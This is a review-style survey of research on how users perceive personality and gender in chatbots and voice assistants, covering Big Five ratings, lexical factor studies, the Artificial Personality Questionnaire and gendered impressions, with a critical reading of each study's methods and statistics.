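Völkel and colleagues focused on extraversion and gave people more time with each system. Their 34 participants, all native speakers of British English, used three chatbots on the messaging app Telegram for four days each, in varying order. The chatbots followed fixed scripts and asked about daily stress. The extraverted one sent long, informal messages with emojis, the user's name and stretched words such as "perfecttt". The introverted one sent brief, formal messages with rare words such as "transpire". The average one had neither set of cues. All three had women's names, so gender did not vary.

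After four days with a chatbot, participants rated it from 1 to 5 on the twelve extraversion items of the BFI-2. The mean score was 4.01 for the extraverted chatbot, 3.41 for the average one and 3.32 for the introverted one. People average 3.23 on this scale, so the "introverted" chatbot seemed slightly more extraverted than a typical person. Participants noticed that it was formal and concise but took this as a sign of conscientiousness. Völkel and colleagues suggest that a truly introverted chatbot might not start conversations, whereas theirs messaged users every day.

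Yamamoto and Komatani (2026), in *Personality Expression in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, tested all five traits. They took excerpts from ten Japanese conversations between a person and a human-controlled agent, and had GPT-4 rewrite only the agent's side, using prompts with adjectives for a high or low level of one trait. In the first experiment, 100 crowd workers each read ten dialogues and rated the agent on a Japanese version of the TIPI. In the next table, each row gives the trait in the prompt, and each column shows how much higher the average rating was with the high prompt than with the low one.

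| Trait in the prompt | Extraversion | Openness | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | +1.8 | +1.1 | +2.1 | +0.3 | −1.0 |
| Openness | +1.3 | +1.2 | +1.6 | +1.1 | −1.1 |
| Agreeableness | +1.0 | +1.4 | +3.5 | +1.4 | −1.7 |
| Conscientiousness | +1.4 | +1.1 | +2.1 | +2.0 | −1.9 |
| Neuroticism | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.7 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

If readers could recognise each trait separately, the largest number in each row would be on the diagonal, but this is true only for agreeableness. Prompts for extraversion, openness and conscientiousness all changed perceived agreeableness more than the trait they named. Readers seem to have judged mainly whether the agent was pleasant, and they hardly noticed neuroticism.

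Yamamoto and Komatani argue that a system should express fewer than five traits. In observers' ratings of the human participants in 155 conversations, three dimensions accounted for 86 per cent of the variation. They interpreted these as extraversion with openness, agreeableness with conscientiousness, and neuroticism. The first pairing is well supported, because extraversion and openness had a correlation of .68. The second is doubtful, because conscientiousness loaded .73 on the neuroticism factor and only .43 on the factor it was supposed to share with agreeableness.

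The second experiment used these three combinations, with 90 new raters. The prompt for extraversion and openness raised the rating of that pair by 1.1 points, but it raised agreeableness and conscientiousness by just as much. The prompt for agreeableness and conscientiousness raised its own pair by 1.0 and left extraversion and openness almost unchanged. The difference for neuroticism, 3.4 against 3.1, was not significant. According to the abstract, only extraversion and openness come across reliably in text, but according to the discussion, both pairs do. The results fit the discussion better, and the prompt for agreeableness and conscientiousness was the more selective of the two.

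Other experiments suggest that text can convey neuroticism. Mairesse and Walker's judges scored two short recommendations three points apart on emotional stability, and Heppner and colleagues raised neuroticism without trying to. GPT-4 may have written little that sounded anxious, even when the prompt called for it. To find out, researchers would have to check the generated text for signs of anxiety before asking readers about it.

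### What speech adds

Speech gives designers cues that text lacks, and in the third experiment Yamamoto and Komatani used different cues for each combination of traits. To convey extraversion and openness, the agent said "hai" ("yes") every few seconds while the user was speaking. For agreeableness and conscientiousness, it waited 3 seconds instead of half a second before answering. For neuroticism, it began its turns with fillers and alternated between slow and fast speech. Each of 180 raters judged five recordings of about a minute and a half.

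In speech, people now perceived the intended difference in neuroticism, with a mean rating of 3.6 for the high version and 3.0 for the low one. The traits were also easier to tell apart than in text, because each set of cues significantly changed the ratings of only its own traits. But the correlation between the intended and perceived levels fell from .47 in text to .33 in speech for extraversion and openness, and from .36 to .33 for agreeableness and conscientiousness. It rose only for neuroticism, from .14 to .28.

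The recordings with the operator's original wording and timing scored 4.9 for agreeableness and conscientiousness, compared with 4.8 for the version with long pauses and 4.0 for the one with short pauses. The long pauses therefore did not make the agent seem more agreeable or conscientious than the original, although answering too fast may have made it seem less so. The experiment tested only one synthetic voice in one language, and a three-second silence may create a different impression with another voice or in another language.

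### What users prefer and whom they trust

People can easily recognise a trait in a chatbot and still dislike it. In the experiment by Völkel and colleagues, 21 of the 34 participants ranked the extraverted chatbot first, most often because it was friendly. Others disliked it for similar qualities, calling it "over-friendly" or "too informal". None of the participants' Big Five traits significantly predicted which chatbot they wanted to use again. However, the study was a weak test of whether people prefer chatbots with personalities like their own, because it could detect only medium or large effects and had no chatbot that seemed introverted.

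How much participants wrote did not match how they ranked the chatbots. They used about 36 words to describe a stressful event to the average chatbot and 16 more to the introverted one, a significant difference. They used 8.5 more words with the extraverted chatbot than with the average one, but this difference was not significant. Völkel and colleagues conclude that people engaged more with the introverted chatbot, and suggest they may have taken its formal manner more seriously. But the researchers compared its word count only with the average chatbot's, so the data do not show that people wrote more to it than to their favourite.

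Rahman and Desai asked how strongly a language-model assistant should express its personality. They had 150 American adults spend up to ten minutes planning a day in New York with GPT-4o. The prompt set all five traits low for a third of the participants, medium for another third and high for the rest, with neuroticism reversed so that "high" meant emotionally stable. The prompt also described each trait level and gave instructions on tone and wording.

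The medium assistant did best. Users rated it significantly higher than the low one on all six measures: intelligence, enjoyment, human-likeness, intention to use it, trust and likeability. It beat the high assistant significantly only on intelligence and likeability. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 5.30 for the low assistant, 5.79 for the medium one and 5.52 for the high one. Rahman and Desai describe an inverted U, in which too much personality is as bad as too little. The results support that for intelligence and likeability, but for trust they show only that the low assistant did worse than the medium one. Users' comments suggest why the extremes did worse. One user found the low assistant "a little flat", and another said the high one was exhausting, "like a teenage cheerleader".

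The "low" assistant's prompt did more than weaken its personality. It asked for low agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, which are undesirable in a travel planner whatever their strength. Because all five traits changed together, it is impossible to tell which one users objected to. A neutral assistant with no trait instructions would have been a useful comparison.

The researchers also calculated how similar each user was to the assistant. They coded its traits as 1, 3 or 5 and computed

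similarity = 1 − √(sum of the five squared differences) / √80,

where √80 is the largest possible distance. Similarity correlated with all six measures, between .23 and .30. But most users score near or above the middle of the human scale, so they are automatically closest to the medium assistant. Take someone with scores of 4 for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, 2.5 for extraversion and 3.5 for emotional stability, which is close to the sample's average. This person's similarity is .79 with the medium assistant, .62 with the high one and .33 with the low one. The score therefore mostly reflects which assistant the person was given. When Rahman and Desai controlled for that, similarity explained only another 2.5 per cent of the variation in trust, at the edge of significance, and nothing significant for the other measures. The experiment gives little support to the idea that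 people prefer an assistant like themselves.

Heppner and colleagues also found that trust did not follow perceived personality. The social phrases made their bot seem much warmer but left ratings of trust and competence almost unchanged. They think that trust in machines depends mainly on how well the machines perform, and their bot had no task at which it could succeed or fail. Studies with real tasks and mistakes would show whether a friendly manner still matters once users know how good the system is.

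### How far raters agree

Readers can disagree widely about a bot's personality even when two versions of it get clearly different average ratings. In Heppner and colleagues' experiment, everyone in a group read the same nine replies, so differences within the group came from the readers. Among readers of the social version, extraversion ratings had a standard deviation of 1.16 points, about as large as the 1.21-point effect of the social phrases. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the social version would rate the bot as more extraverted than a randomly chosen reader of the plain version about 78 times in 100.

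Users still disagreed about a chatbot's extraversion after longer contact. In Völkel and colleagues' study, participants' extraversion ratings of the same chatbot after four days had standard deviations between .54 and .72. Self-ratings on the same scale have a standard deviation of .80, so users disagreed about a single chatbot almost as much as people differ in their self-rated extraversion. Some of this disagreement reflects real differences in what users saw, because each had a separate conversation, but the scripts were fixed.

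Averaging over many raters cancels most individual differences, so a study can reliably find that one version of a system seems more extraverted than another. It is harder for a company to make every customer perceive the same personality. In Yamamoto and Komatani's spoken dialogues, the intended level correlated at .28 to .33 with individual ratings, explaining only about 8 to 11 per cent of their variation.

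The scales themselves add noise. In Heppner and colleagues' data, the TIPI's two agreeableness items had an alpha of only .40, which implies a correlation of .25 between them. They take this as a possible sign that human personality measures do not suit chatbots. This is weak evidence because the TIPI's design tends to produce low alphas with people too.

### What ratings on a human scale measure

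Users may rate a chatbot as enthusiastic only because its messages are worded that way, for example when it writes "perfecttt" or is always "looking forward" to the next chat. If users inferred a general trait, as people do with one another, their ratings should also rise on parts of extraversion that are less obvious from the wording. Völkel and colleagues' item scores allow a rough test. Their three chatbots differed as intended on most items, but not meaningfully on having an assertive personality, finding it hard to influence people, preferring others to take charge or being less active than other people. Users saw the extraverted chatbot as cheerful and sociable, but not as meaningfully more assertive than the others, even though it was scripted to give commands.

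Some of these items, such as the comparison with other people's activity, may not fit a chatbot. Questionnaires designed for people also leave out things that users notice about chatbots. Before they saw the questionnaire, participants described each chatbot in their own words, and about 14 per cent of the distinct descriptions did not fit any Big Five trait. Many of these concerned how usable or artificial the chatbot seemed. Users also called the average chatbot "robotic", although its extraversion score was close to a typical person's.

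The spread of impressions from one trait to another has two possible explanations. Users who meet an enthusiastic agent may infer that it is also kind and reliable, as they would with a person. Or they may like the agent and rate it highly on everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. The halo effect fits Yamamoto and Komatani's text ratings well, since most prompts raised all the desirable traits together and lowered neuroticism. It fits Heppner and colleagues' ratings less well, because the social phrases raised both extraversion and neuroticism.

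Effects on outcomes other than trait ratings are better evidence that users respond to a personality. Nass and colleagues found that people matched with a similar computer were more satisfied with their own work, which is hard to explain if they had merely noticed its commands. Rahman and Desai's experiment measured many such outcomes, but users never rated the assistant's personality. The researchers instead checked their prompts by having GPT-4o answer a 20-item Big Five questionnaire 40 times in each condition. Its answers fell in the intended range every time for the low and high versions and 90 per cent of the time for the medium one. This check shows how the model answers the questionnaire under each prompt, but users may have perceived a different personality.

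People use their impressions of one another to predict behavior, and Heppner and colleagues suggest that they can use a machine's perceived personality in the same way. None of these experiments tested whether such predictions are accurate. Researchers could show users a few conversations, ask them how the system would handle a new situation, such as an angry complaint or a missed deadline, and then compare their predictions with what the system does.

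## Surveys of the words people use to describe conversational agents

Questionnaires such as the TIPI and the BFI-2 only let users report traits chosen in advance. If users mainly notice that a voice assistant is robotic or slow, these questionnaires will miss it. The Big Five came from a more open procedure, which started from the words people use to describe one another. Völkel and colleagues (2020) repeated this procedure for voice assistants and found ten factors, which differ from the Big Five in both number and content.

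### From collected words to ten factors

Psychologists took their personality words from dictionaries, but a dictionary does not show which words people use for Siri or Alexa. Völkel and colleagues collected adjectives in three ways. In an online survey, 135 people each gave five adjectives for the personality of one assistant. "Helpful" was the most common (34 per cent of people), followed by "friendly" and "funny", but about two thirds of the 228 different words came from only one person each. In a laboratory, 30 people used Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant for seven tasks each, such as sending a message or asking for a joke, and then described each assistant's personality. They had practised by describing a friend or relative. The descriptions of the assistants gave 176 words, 110 of them new.

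The third source was 30,000 app-store reviews of Google Assistant, Alexa and Cortana. A program extracted the adjectives and adverbs, and two researchers read samples of the reviews to decide whether each word described the assistant itself. They kept 383 words, including "laggy", "magical" and "romantic", and 288 of these were new. Only 28 words appeared in all three collections, so a fourth method would probably have found more words.

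The researchers added Goldberg's list of 339 adjectives for people to these words, which brought the total to 870. They removed slang, difficult or ambiguous words, physical descriptions, and words that only praise or insult, such as "awesome" and "crappy". Where the list contained a word and its negation, such as "honest" and "dishonest", they kept only the positive form. That left 592 words. They then used a thesaurus to group synonyms and usually kept the most common unambiguous word from each group, replacing "enterprising" with "assertive", for example. After a final manual check, 349 words remained.

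Finally, 744 people in the United States rated how typical each of the 349 words was of the assistant they used most. Of the participants, 41 per cent rated Google Assistant, 33 per cent Alexa and 26 per cent Siri. A statistical criterion suggested ten factors, which together explained 49 per cent of the variance in the ratings.

| Factor | Sample words | Nearest Big Five trait |
|---|---|---|
| Confrontational | abusive, deceitful, combative, stingy | Low agreeableness |
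| Dysfunctional | lazy, moody, forgetful, inoperable | Low conscientiousness, neuroticism |
| Serviceable | informative, accurate, thorough, user-friendly | Conscientiousness, in part |
| Unstable | nervous, anxious, grumpy, temperamental | Neuroticism |
| Approachable | peaceful, gentle, respectful, calm | Agreeableness |
| Social-Entertaining | humorous, playful, cheerful, chatty | Extraversion |
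| Social-Inclined | agreeable, kind, friendly, patient | Agreeableness |
| Social-Assisting | pragmatic, diplomatic, discreet, meticulous | Agreeableness, conscientiousness |
| Self-Conscious | assertive, creative, artistic, proud | Openness, extraversion |
| Artificial | synthetic, robotic, monotonous, fake | None |

Völkel and colleagues link Approachable, Social-Inclined and Social-Assisting to agreeableness, Unstable to neuroticism, and part of Serviceable to conscientiousness. The other matches in the table are based on the words in each factor. The matches for extraversion and openness are the least clear, because one factor contains "chatty" and "enthusiastic" while another combines "assertive" with "creative" and "artistic".

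The Serviceable factor combines words that would indicate conscientiousness in a person, such as "organized" and "dependable", with words for a good product, such as "convenient" and "responsive". The Dysfunctional factor similarly combines "moody" with "inoperable". Users apparently don't separate an assistant's character from how well it works, so some of the ten factors may not be about personality. The researchers meant to exclude words for an assistant's effect on the user, so they kept "bored" and dropped "boring", but "useful" and "annoying" stayed on the list.

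### Three assistants and 744 raters

Factor analysis looks for patterns in how ratings differ, and in this survey most of the differences were between raters. If everyone who rated the same assistant had given the same answers, the data would contain only three profiles, one each for Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant. Three profiles can differ along at most two dimensions, so at least eight of the ten factors must depend on disagreement among people who rated the same assistant.

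Some of the disagreement between people rating the same assistant reflects real differences in experience. One owner of a smart speaker may have a faulty microphone, and another may use the device mainly for jokes. But people also differ in how much they like an assistant and in how they use a rating scale. In the peer-rating studies behind the Big Five, the people being rated differed too, so a factor could describe real differences between them. When everyone rates the same product, a factor such as Unstable may instead describe differences in how annoyed its owners are.

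The correlations between the factors suggest that something like this happened. Confrontational and Unstable correlate .64, sharing about 41 per cent of their variance, and Confrontational and Dysfunctional correlate .42. People who found an assistant bad in one way tended to find it bad in others. More surprisingly, Confrontational also correlates positively with Social-Assisting (.27) and Social-Entertaining (.24). It is hard to see why an assistant that seems more abusive should also seem more diplomatic, but yea-saying or careless answering would produce this pattern. Dropping the negative half of each pair of opposites had also removed a protection against yea-saying. People took 17 minutes on average to finish the survey, or less than three seconds per word. The researchers excluded anyone who took less than eight minutes or missed more than a quarter of the attention checks, but this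 would not have caught every careless answer.

The ten factors also leave half of the variance unexplained, and 86 of the 349 words did not clearly belong to any one factor. Völkel and colleagues point out that Big Five models of people leave a comparable share of the variance unexplained. They present the ten factors as a starting point that others need to validate. They also suggest that the ten may fall under a few broader dimensions, which would fit the strong correlations among the negative factors.

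Finding ten factors instead of five is weak evidence against the Big Five, since the number of factors depends on which words the analyst includes. A list with "synthetic", "robotic", "mechanic", "digital" and "electronic" is very likely to produce a factor for them. The first stage of the study provides better evidence. People came up with words like "robotic" and "impersonal" on their own, so any description of agents that leaves these out is incomplete. To find out how agents themselves differ, researchers would need ratings of many more agents, averaged over the people who rated each one.

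### Chatbots built on a language model

The assistants of 2020 mostly carried out short commands, and Völkel and colleagues thought more natural conversation might change how people perceived them. In *The Personality Dimensions GPT-3 Expresses During Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2024), Kovačević, Holz and Groß studied chatbots based on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. They collected 147 descriptive words and had 425 new participants rate them. The resulting personality model has eight dimensions: decency, profoundness, instability, vibrancy, engagement, neuroticism, serviceability and subservience.

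Kovačević and colleagues agree with the earlier study that human personality models only partly fit people's impressions of chatbots. They also found that the chatbot's perceived personality differed significantly from that of voice assistants; with voice assistants, users focused more on serviceability and functionality. Each kind of agent may therefore need its own set of personality dimensions. However, the two studies also used different word lists and raters, so the type of agent may not account for all of the difference.

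### The dimensions that users want to adjust

A designer may need to know which of an agent's traits to leave adjustable. In *Identifying Personality Dimensions for Digital Agents*, Braun and Alt considered the Big Five too detailed for many design tasks and looked for a smaller set of traits suited to assistants in cars. They wrote eight characters inspired by films and television, including a friendly, dominant one based on Baloo the bear, an arrogant one based on Sherlock Holmes and an emotionless one based on Spock and HAL 9000. Nineteen people watched a recorded drive and talked to each character in six driving situations, such as running low on fuel. A voice actor had recorded the characters' replies. Participants then rated each character's personality on 13 scales and answered questions about trust and usefulness.

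People liked the bear and a deliberately average character most. They trusted the emotionless character as much as these two but did not associate it with positive feelings. Nearly everyone disliked assistants that were unfriendly or talked too much. People disagreed about how formal the assistant should be and whether it should act as an equal or a subordinate. Braun and Alt therefore recommend an assistant that is friendly to all users and adjustable on two dimensions, from casual to formal and from equal to subordinate.

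Their dimensions come from questionnaires and interviews, without factor analysis, and 19 people from one company cannot represent drivers in general. The researchers also chose characters that varied in dominance and friendliness, so it is unsurprising that the balance of power mattered. But the distinction between traits that everyone wants and traits on which people differ is useful, because only the second kind are worth letting users adjust.

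In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let users control the dimensions from the GPT-3 study. Sixty people talked to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1, with a five-point slider for each of the eight dimensions. Participants set all eight before a conversation and could change one after each of six turns. Each person had three conversations, one about a stressful week at work, one about a nightmare involving a giant talking sandwich, and one about leading a difficult team.

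The researchers grouped participants with similar final settings. In the largest group for each conversation, serviceability had the highest average.

| Conversation | Largest final group | Dimensions averaging 3.5 or more, highest first |
|---|---|---|
| Stressful week | 47 per cent | Serviceability, decency, engagement, vibrancy, profoundness |
| Nightmare | 58 per cent | Serviceability, profoundness, engagement, decency |
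| Leading a team | 58 per cent | Serviceability, decency |

In the stress conversation, a second group of 38 per cent wanted high serviceability and little else. Participants rarely called neuroticism or instability relevant, though they often moved those sliders. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues conclude that designers should build in engagement, decency and serviceability and leave the more disruptive traits adjustable. This advice suits serviceability less well than the other two, because serviceability was also among the settings people changed most in the nightmare conversation.

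When almost everyone wants a high score on a dimension, it resembles a standard of quality more than a personality trait. The study is less clear about how preferences develop during a conversation. According to its results section, 63 per cent of participants in the stress conversation kept experimenting with the sliders, but its discussion describes most of them as having settled early. A quarter of the participants also noticed little effect from the sliders, and some may have moved them out of curiosity.

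Average trust rose from 3.57 to 3.85 on a five-point scale, but the first rating was of automation in general and the second was of this chatbot. The study also had no comparison group using a chatbot with a fixed personality, so it does not show that the sliders increased trust.

### The Artificial Personality Model

In 2026, Dregger and colleagues published a questionnaire meant to combine human and machine dimensions. Their Artificial Personality Model began with seven dimensions. Extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness came from the Big Five. Humour and honesty came from the psychologist Sampo Paunonen, who argued that the Big Five leaves out at least ten dimensions of human personality. Artificiality and serviceability came from the survey of voice assistants. The researchers omitted neuroticism and openness because experts in an earlier study had considered them less relevant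 to conversational agents.

The Artificial Personality Questionnaire covers behaviour that users have observed, with items such as "The system is polite in its dealings". The researchers wrote 127 items and kept 90 after four experts reviewed them. They then tested the questionnaire with a total of 395 people in three experiments, each of which used a different task and varied a different trait.

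In the first study, 172 people asked a chatbot based on GPT-4o for film recommendations. The chatbot used aggressive, friendly or self-deprecating humour, was serious, or had no personality instructions. In the second, 88 people watched a video of a chatbot handling a parcel return with high, medium or low service orientation, or with GPT-4o's ordinary replies. In the third, 135 people asked a chatbot based on GPT-4o-mini whether three emails were phishing attempts. Its versions differed in how artificial they were, and a control group used the model without personality instructions. The prompt for the most artificial version gave the German for "Human recognised. Calculating answer" as an example greeting. The example greeting for the least artificial version began with "Hey" and a smiley.

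The table shows which dimensions appeared as factors in the first and third experiments, with Cronbach's alpha for each. In the second, the researchers could not extract a stable set of factors.

| Dimension | Origin | Film recommendations | Phishing emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Big Five | .87 | .79 |
| Conscientiousness | Big Five | .80 | No factor |
| Extraversion | Big Five | No factor | No factor |
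| Humour | Paunonen | .84 | .93 |
| Honesty | Paunonen | No factor | .80 |
| Service orientation (formerly serviceability) | Voice-assistant survey | .88 | .91 |
| Artificiality | Voice-assistant survey | .65 | .74 |
| Machiavellianism | Unexpected | .73 | .84 |
| Cognitive flexibility | Unexpected | No factor | Not analysed further |

Machiavellianism combines items about manipulation and control, such as lying to the user or pushing them towards a decision. The researchers had assigned these items to honesty and artificiality. The factor appeared in both experiments, so it belongs to the core version of the model, along with agreeableness, humour, service orientation and artificiality. The core version has 41 items, and a longer version with 69 items adds conscientiousness and honesty.

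Varying a trait between groups makes its items rise and fall together, which helps to create a factor. The humour factor in the film experiment and the artificiality factor in the phishing experiment are therefore weak evidence that these traits are general dimensions of perceived personality. Each factor also appeared in the experiment that did not vary that trait, which is better evidence. But with so few people answering about 90 items, chance can affect which items group together. Dregger and colleagues call for larger samples to confirm the structure.

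In the parcel experiment, alpha was .96 for agreeableness, .95 for conscientiousness and .97 for service orientation, even though no stable factors appeared. Dregger and colleagues suggest that answers were consistent because participants could skip items that seemed unsuitable. A simpler explanation is that one version of the chatbot was very bad. People's average likelihood of recommending it was 2.1 out of 10 for the low-service version and 9.3 for the high-service version. If people rate a bad chatbot low on everything and a good one high on everything, all the scales will look reliable, even if they measure much the same thing.

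### The missing extraversion factor

Extraversion is probably the trait that chatbot researchers have studied most, so its absence is the most striking result. Dregger and colleagues attribute it to the role of machines, explaining that chatbots rarely start a conversation, which makes sociability hard to observe, and that users do not want a machine that pursues its own agenda. Items about positive energy, which the researchers had counted as part of extraversion, grouped with agreeableness in both experiments.

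But whether users want a trait does not determine whether its items correlate, and none of the three experiments varied extraversion. When everyone discusses phishing emails with a chatbot that follows the same decision tree, its sociability differs little from one person to the next. Some items may also have measured another trait. "The system has a positive attitude towards the user" could easily be an agreeableness item. In the parcel experiment, the extraversion items had an alpha of .77, which is acceptable by the usual rule of thumb, though the assertiveness items reached only .22.

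Other studies with more raters or more varied chatbots did find something like extraversion. The voice-assistant survey has a factor that includes "chatty", "social" and "enthusiastic", and the GPT-3 study has a factor called vibrancy. When Völkel and colleagues later scripted chatbots to differ in extraversion, users' ratings on the BFI-2 scale also differed. The missing factor therefore shows only that extraversion did not stand out in those particular tasks, and the trait may still apply to machines.

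### The BFI-2 in the phishing experiment

Participants in the phishing experiment also rated the chatbot on the BFI-2-S, the 30-item short form of the BFI-2. Its reliability was very poor.

| Trait | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|
| Openness | .53 |
| Conscientiousness | .46 |
| Agreeableness | .42 |
| Neuroticism | .42 |
| Extraversion | .25 |

Each trait has six items, so an alpha of .25 implies an average correlation between items of only about .05. How sociable someone found the chatbot would barely predict how energetic they found it. The factor analysis also failed. When the researchers extracted five factors, the first mixed items from extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism and openness, and seven items belonged to no factor. A four-factor solution was no easier to interpret.

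Participants could also mark items as unsuitable for judging a machine. On average, 31 of the 135 participants rejected each BFI item, compared with about 20 for each item of the new questionnaire. The difference was significant, but about 15 per cent of participants still rejected a typical item written for judging machines.

These results are a strong reason to check the BFI-2's reliability when using it with chatbots, which Dregger and colleagues say many researchers fail to do. They are less conclusive as a comparison between the two questionnaires. The researchers scored the BFI by its fixed key, but grouped the items of their own questionnaire using a factor analysis of the same data from which they computed alpha. The BFI also balances forward- and reverse-keyed items, while nearly all the items in the new questionnaire are forward-keyed, so yea-saying lowers alpha on the BFI and raises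 it on the new questionnaire.

The sample may also have been part of the problem, since an established trust scale also failed in the same experiment, with an alpha of only .45. If participants answered the questionnaires in the order the researchers list them, the BFI came after 89 other items, when people may have been tired. A short exchange about suspicious emails also gives little basis for judging whether a chatbot is untidy or has artistic interests. A fairer test would put the BFI first for half the participants and use agents that clearly differ on its five traits.

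### New dimensions or old traits renamed

Dregger and colleagues' main example of old traits under new labels is the voice-assistant survey, where three of the ten factors resemble agreeableness. Those three correlate with one another at .22 to .45, so they could be narrower parts of one broad trait. The later history of the GPT-3 model also supports the objection. According to Dregger and colleagues, its developers later used only five dimensions: vibrancy, conscientiousness, civility, artificiality and neuroticism. Two of these have Big Five names, and vibrancy and civility sound close to extraversion and agreeableness, so only artificiality is clearly new.

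The objection also applies to the Artificial Personality Model. Its cognitive flexibility factor combines adaptability with the opposite of simple-mindedness, and the researchers describe simple-mindedness with phrases such as "little to no imagination" and "not open-minded". In people, this factor is close to openness. Dregger and colleagues set it aside because they regard it as an ability rather than a trait, but they may have found a Big Five dimension they had deliberately left out.

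However, similar names don't prove that two dimensions are the same. Machiavellianism and agreeableness correlated at only −.03 in the phishing experiment, although they sound like opposites and should have a strong negative correlation if they were. Users apparently judged whether the chatbot was manipulative separately from whether it was kind, which makes sense because a chatbot can be polite while steering people towards a purchase. Agreeableness and service orientation correlated at .35, so they overlap somewhat but are far from identical.

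A direct test would have the same people rate many agents on both the old and the new scales. If a new scale correlated almost perfectly with an old one after correction for unreliability, it would measure the same trait under another name. A new scale would add information if including it alongside the old scales improved predictions of trust or continued use. The phishing experiment included both questionnaires, but Dregger and colleagues did not compute the correlations because the BFI was so unreliable. With alphas of .42 and .79, even two scales that measured the same agreeableness could correlate at most √(.42 × .79) = .58.

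Artificiality is the strongest candidate for a new dimension. It appeared in the voice-assistant survey and in both of Dregger and colleagues' experiments that produced factors, and none of the Big Five traits covers it. It also describes an agent's manner, not just the fact that it is a machine. Everyone in the phishing experiment knew they were talking to a machine, but they rated the most artificial version 4.1 on average for machine-likeness and the least artificial version 2.3. Their ratings of the user experience and their trust in the chatbot's recommendation did not differ significantly between versions.

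## Gender that users attribute to dialogue systems

Lexical studies exclude words for gender by rule, so the survey of voice assistants could not have found a gender dimension even if everyone had thought of Alexa as a woman. Perceived gender may still affect Big Five scores, because a common stereotype associates women with warmth and men with competence. If users apply this stereotype to machines, they could rate the same words differently on agreeableness or conscientiousness depending on whether the system seems female or male.

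### Where the impression comes from

Designers themselves often give a dialogue system its gender. *Ethics, Gender, and Agents* (Jung, 2022) cites a count of 1,375 chatbots, of which 874 had at least one gendered cue, and about 77 per cent of those 874 counted as female. Siri, Alexa and Cortana launched with female voices and names in most markets, according to *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026).

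An assistant with no name, voice or picture can still seem male or female because of how it writes. In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) had 1,060 American adults hold five three-minute text conversations each with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. In each conversation, the model was prompted to perform one of seven levels of gender, from very masculine to very feminine, and the participant then rated it on the same scale. Average ratings followed the prompts but were less extreme. Models with feminine prompts wrote longer replies with words like "aww" and "sweetie", while those with masculine prompts were brief and direct. Subject matter also influenced ratings. One participant rated a "very feminine" model as slightly masculine because its knowledge of mixed martial arts made it sound like a husband or brother.

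The task a chatbot performs can reverse the gender that users attribute to it. *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female* (Wong and Kim, 2023) reports five studies with 1,552 people, most of whom watched a short video of ChatGPT performing a task. In 13 of 14 groups, most of the people who leaned towards a gender leaned male. The exception was a group that watched ChatGPT give emotional support, where only 31 per cent did. Similarly, Han and colleagues found that the male default for chatbots weakened to roughly neutral when the chatbot had a nursing role.

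In *Beyond or within the binary?*, Lai and Tang (2026) heard similar associations from 12 young users in China. One found DeepSeek good at structured outlines and compared it to a "science/engineering guy", while he preferred Kimi for polishing text and compared it to a "liberal arts girl". Another said AI felt like a mother or older sister when he used it for psychological counselling.

### An exam chatbot in three styles

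Vanderlyn, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *It seemed like an annoying woman*, tested whether style alone leads people to assign a gender to a chatbot. Their text chatbot answered questions about exam registration and had no deliberate gender cues. In the main experiment, 127 people in the United States imagined that they were students and worked through a fixed list of questions with one of three versions, which all gave the same information.

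The impersonal version used passive sentences without "I" or "you". When a student had missed a deadline, the empathetic version said it was "really sorry", and the direct version told the student to "pay attention to registration deadlines!" The researchers based the empathetic and direct styles on the Myers-Briggs typology, which sorts people into types instead of scoring them on five traits. They chose one type described with adjectives that people tend to associate with women, such as "warm" and "sympathetic", and one described with adjectives that people tend to associate with men, such as "assertive" and "logical".

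The table shows the differences between average ratings on scales from 1 to 5. An asterisk marks a difference that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Rating | Empathetic minus impersonal | Direct minus impersonal | Direct minus empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlikeness | +0.94* | +0.77* | −0.18 |
| Likability | +0.74* | +0.08 | −0.66* |
| Acceptance of the language style | +0.49* | −0.05 | −0.54* |

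Both the empathetic and the direct chatbot seemed more human than the impersonal one, but only the empathetic one was more likable. Seven people complained that the direct chatbot was rude or harsh. On a scale from −24 to 24, people's reported feelings were 6 points more positive after using the empathetic chatbot than after using the impersonal one, but this difference was not significant after correction.

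The questionnaire then asked, "If you had to assign a gender to the chatbot, what would it be". Participants could choose male, female or genderless, and 85 of the 127 chose genderless. Of the 12 people who gave the impersonal chatbot a gender, 10 said it was male. Those who gave the empathetic chatbot a gender usually chose their own, with a correlation of .73 between the participant's gender and the chatbot's. Answers for the direct chatbot showed no pattern, although the researchers had based it on stereotypically masculine adjectives.

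Vanderlyn and colleagues suggest that an empathetic style without explicit gender cues lets users project their own gender onto a chatbot, which may help designers avoid negative stereotypes. If users had followed the stereotype that empathy is feminine, both men and women would have called the empathetic chatbot female. The evidence is thin, because the published percentages imply that only about 17 people gave this chatbot a gender. People who see their own gender in a chatbot also do not always like it. Of the six people who explained their choice of gender by saying that the chatbot was rude, harsh or nagging, four had chosen their own gender, including a woman who said it "seemed like an annoying woman".

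### How the question changes the answer

Wong and Kim asked about ChatGPT's gender in several ways and got very different answers.

| Question | Male | Female | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is ChatGPT male or female? | 75% | 25% | Not offered |
| Is it male, neutral or female? | 7% | 0% | 93% |
| What human first name would you give it, and which gender is most associated with that name? | 69% | 17% | 15% |

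The groups who answered the first two questions had watched different videos, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Most people apparently chose a gender only because they had to. Wong and Kim still count the 7 per cent who chose male as support for a male default, since nobody chose female, but that is only seven people. They defend scales without a midpoint, arguing that a neutral option lets people hide a slight association. Such scales are a reasonable way to find out which gender people lean towards, but they cannot show whether people had thought of the system as gendered before anyone asked.

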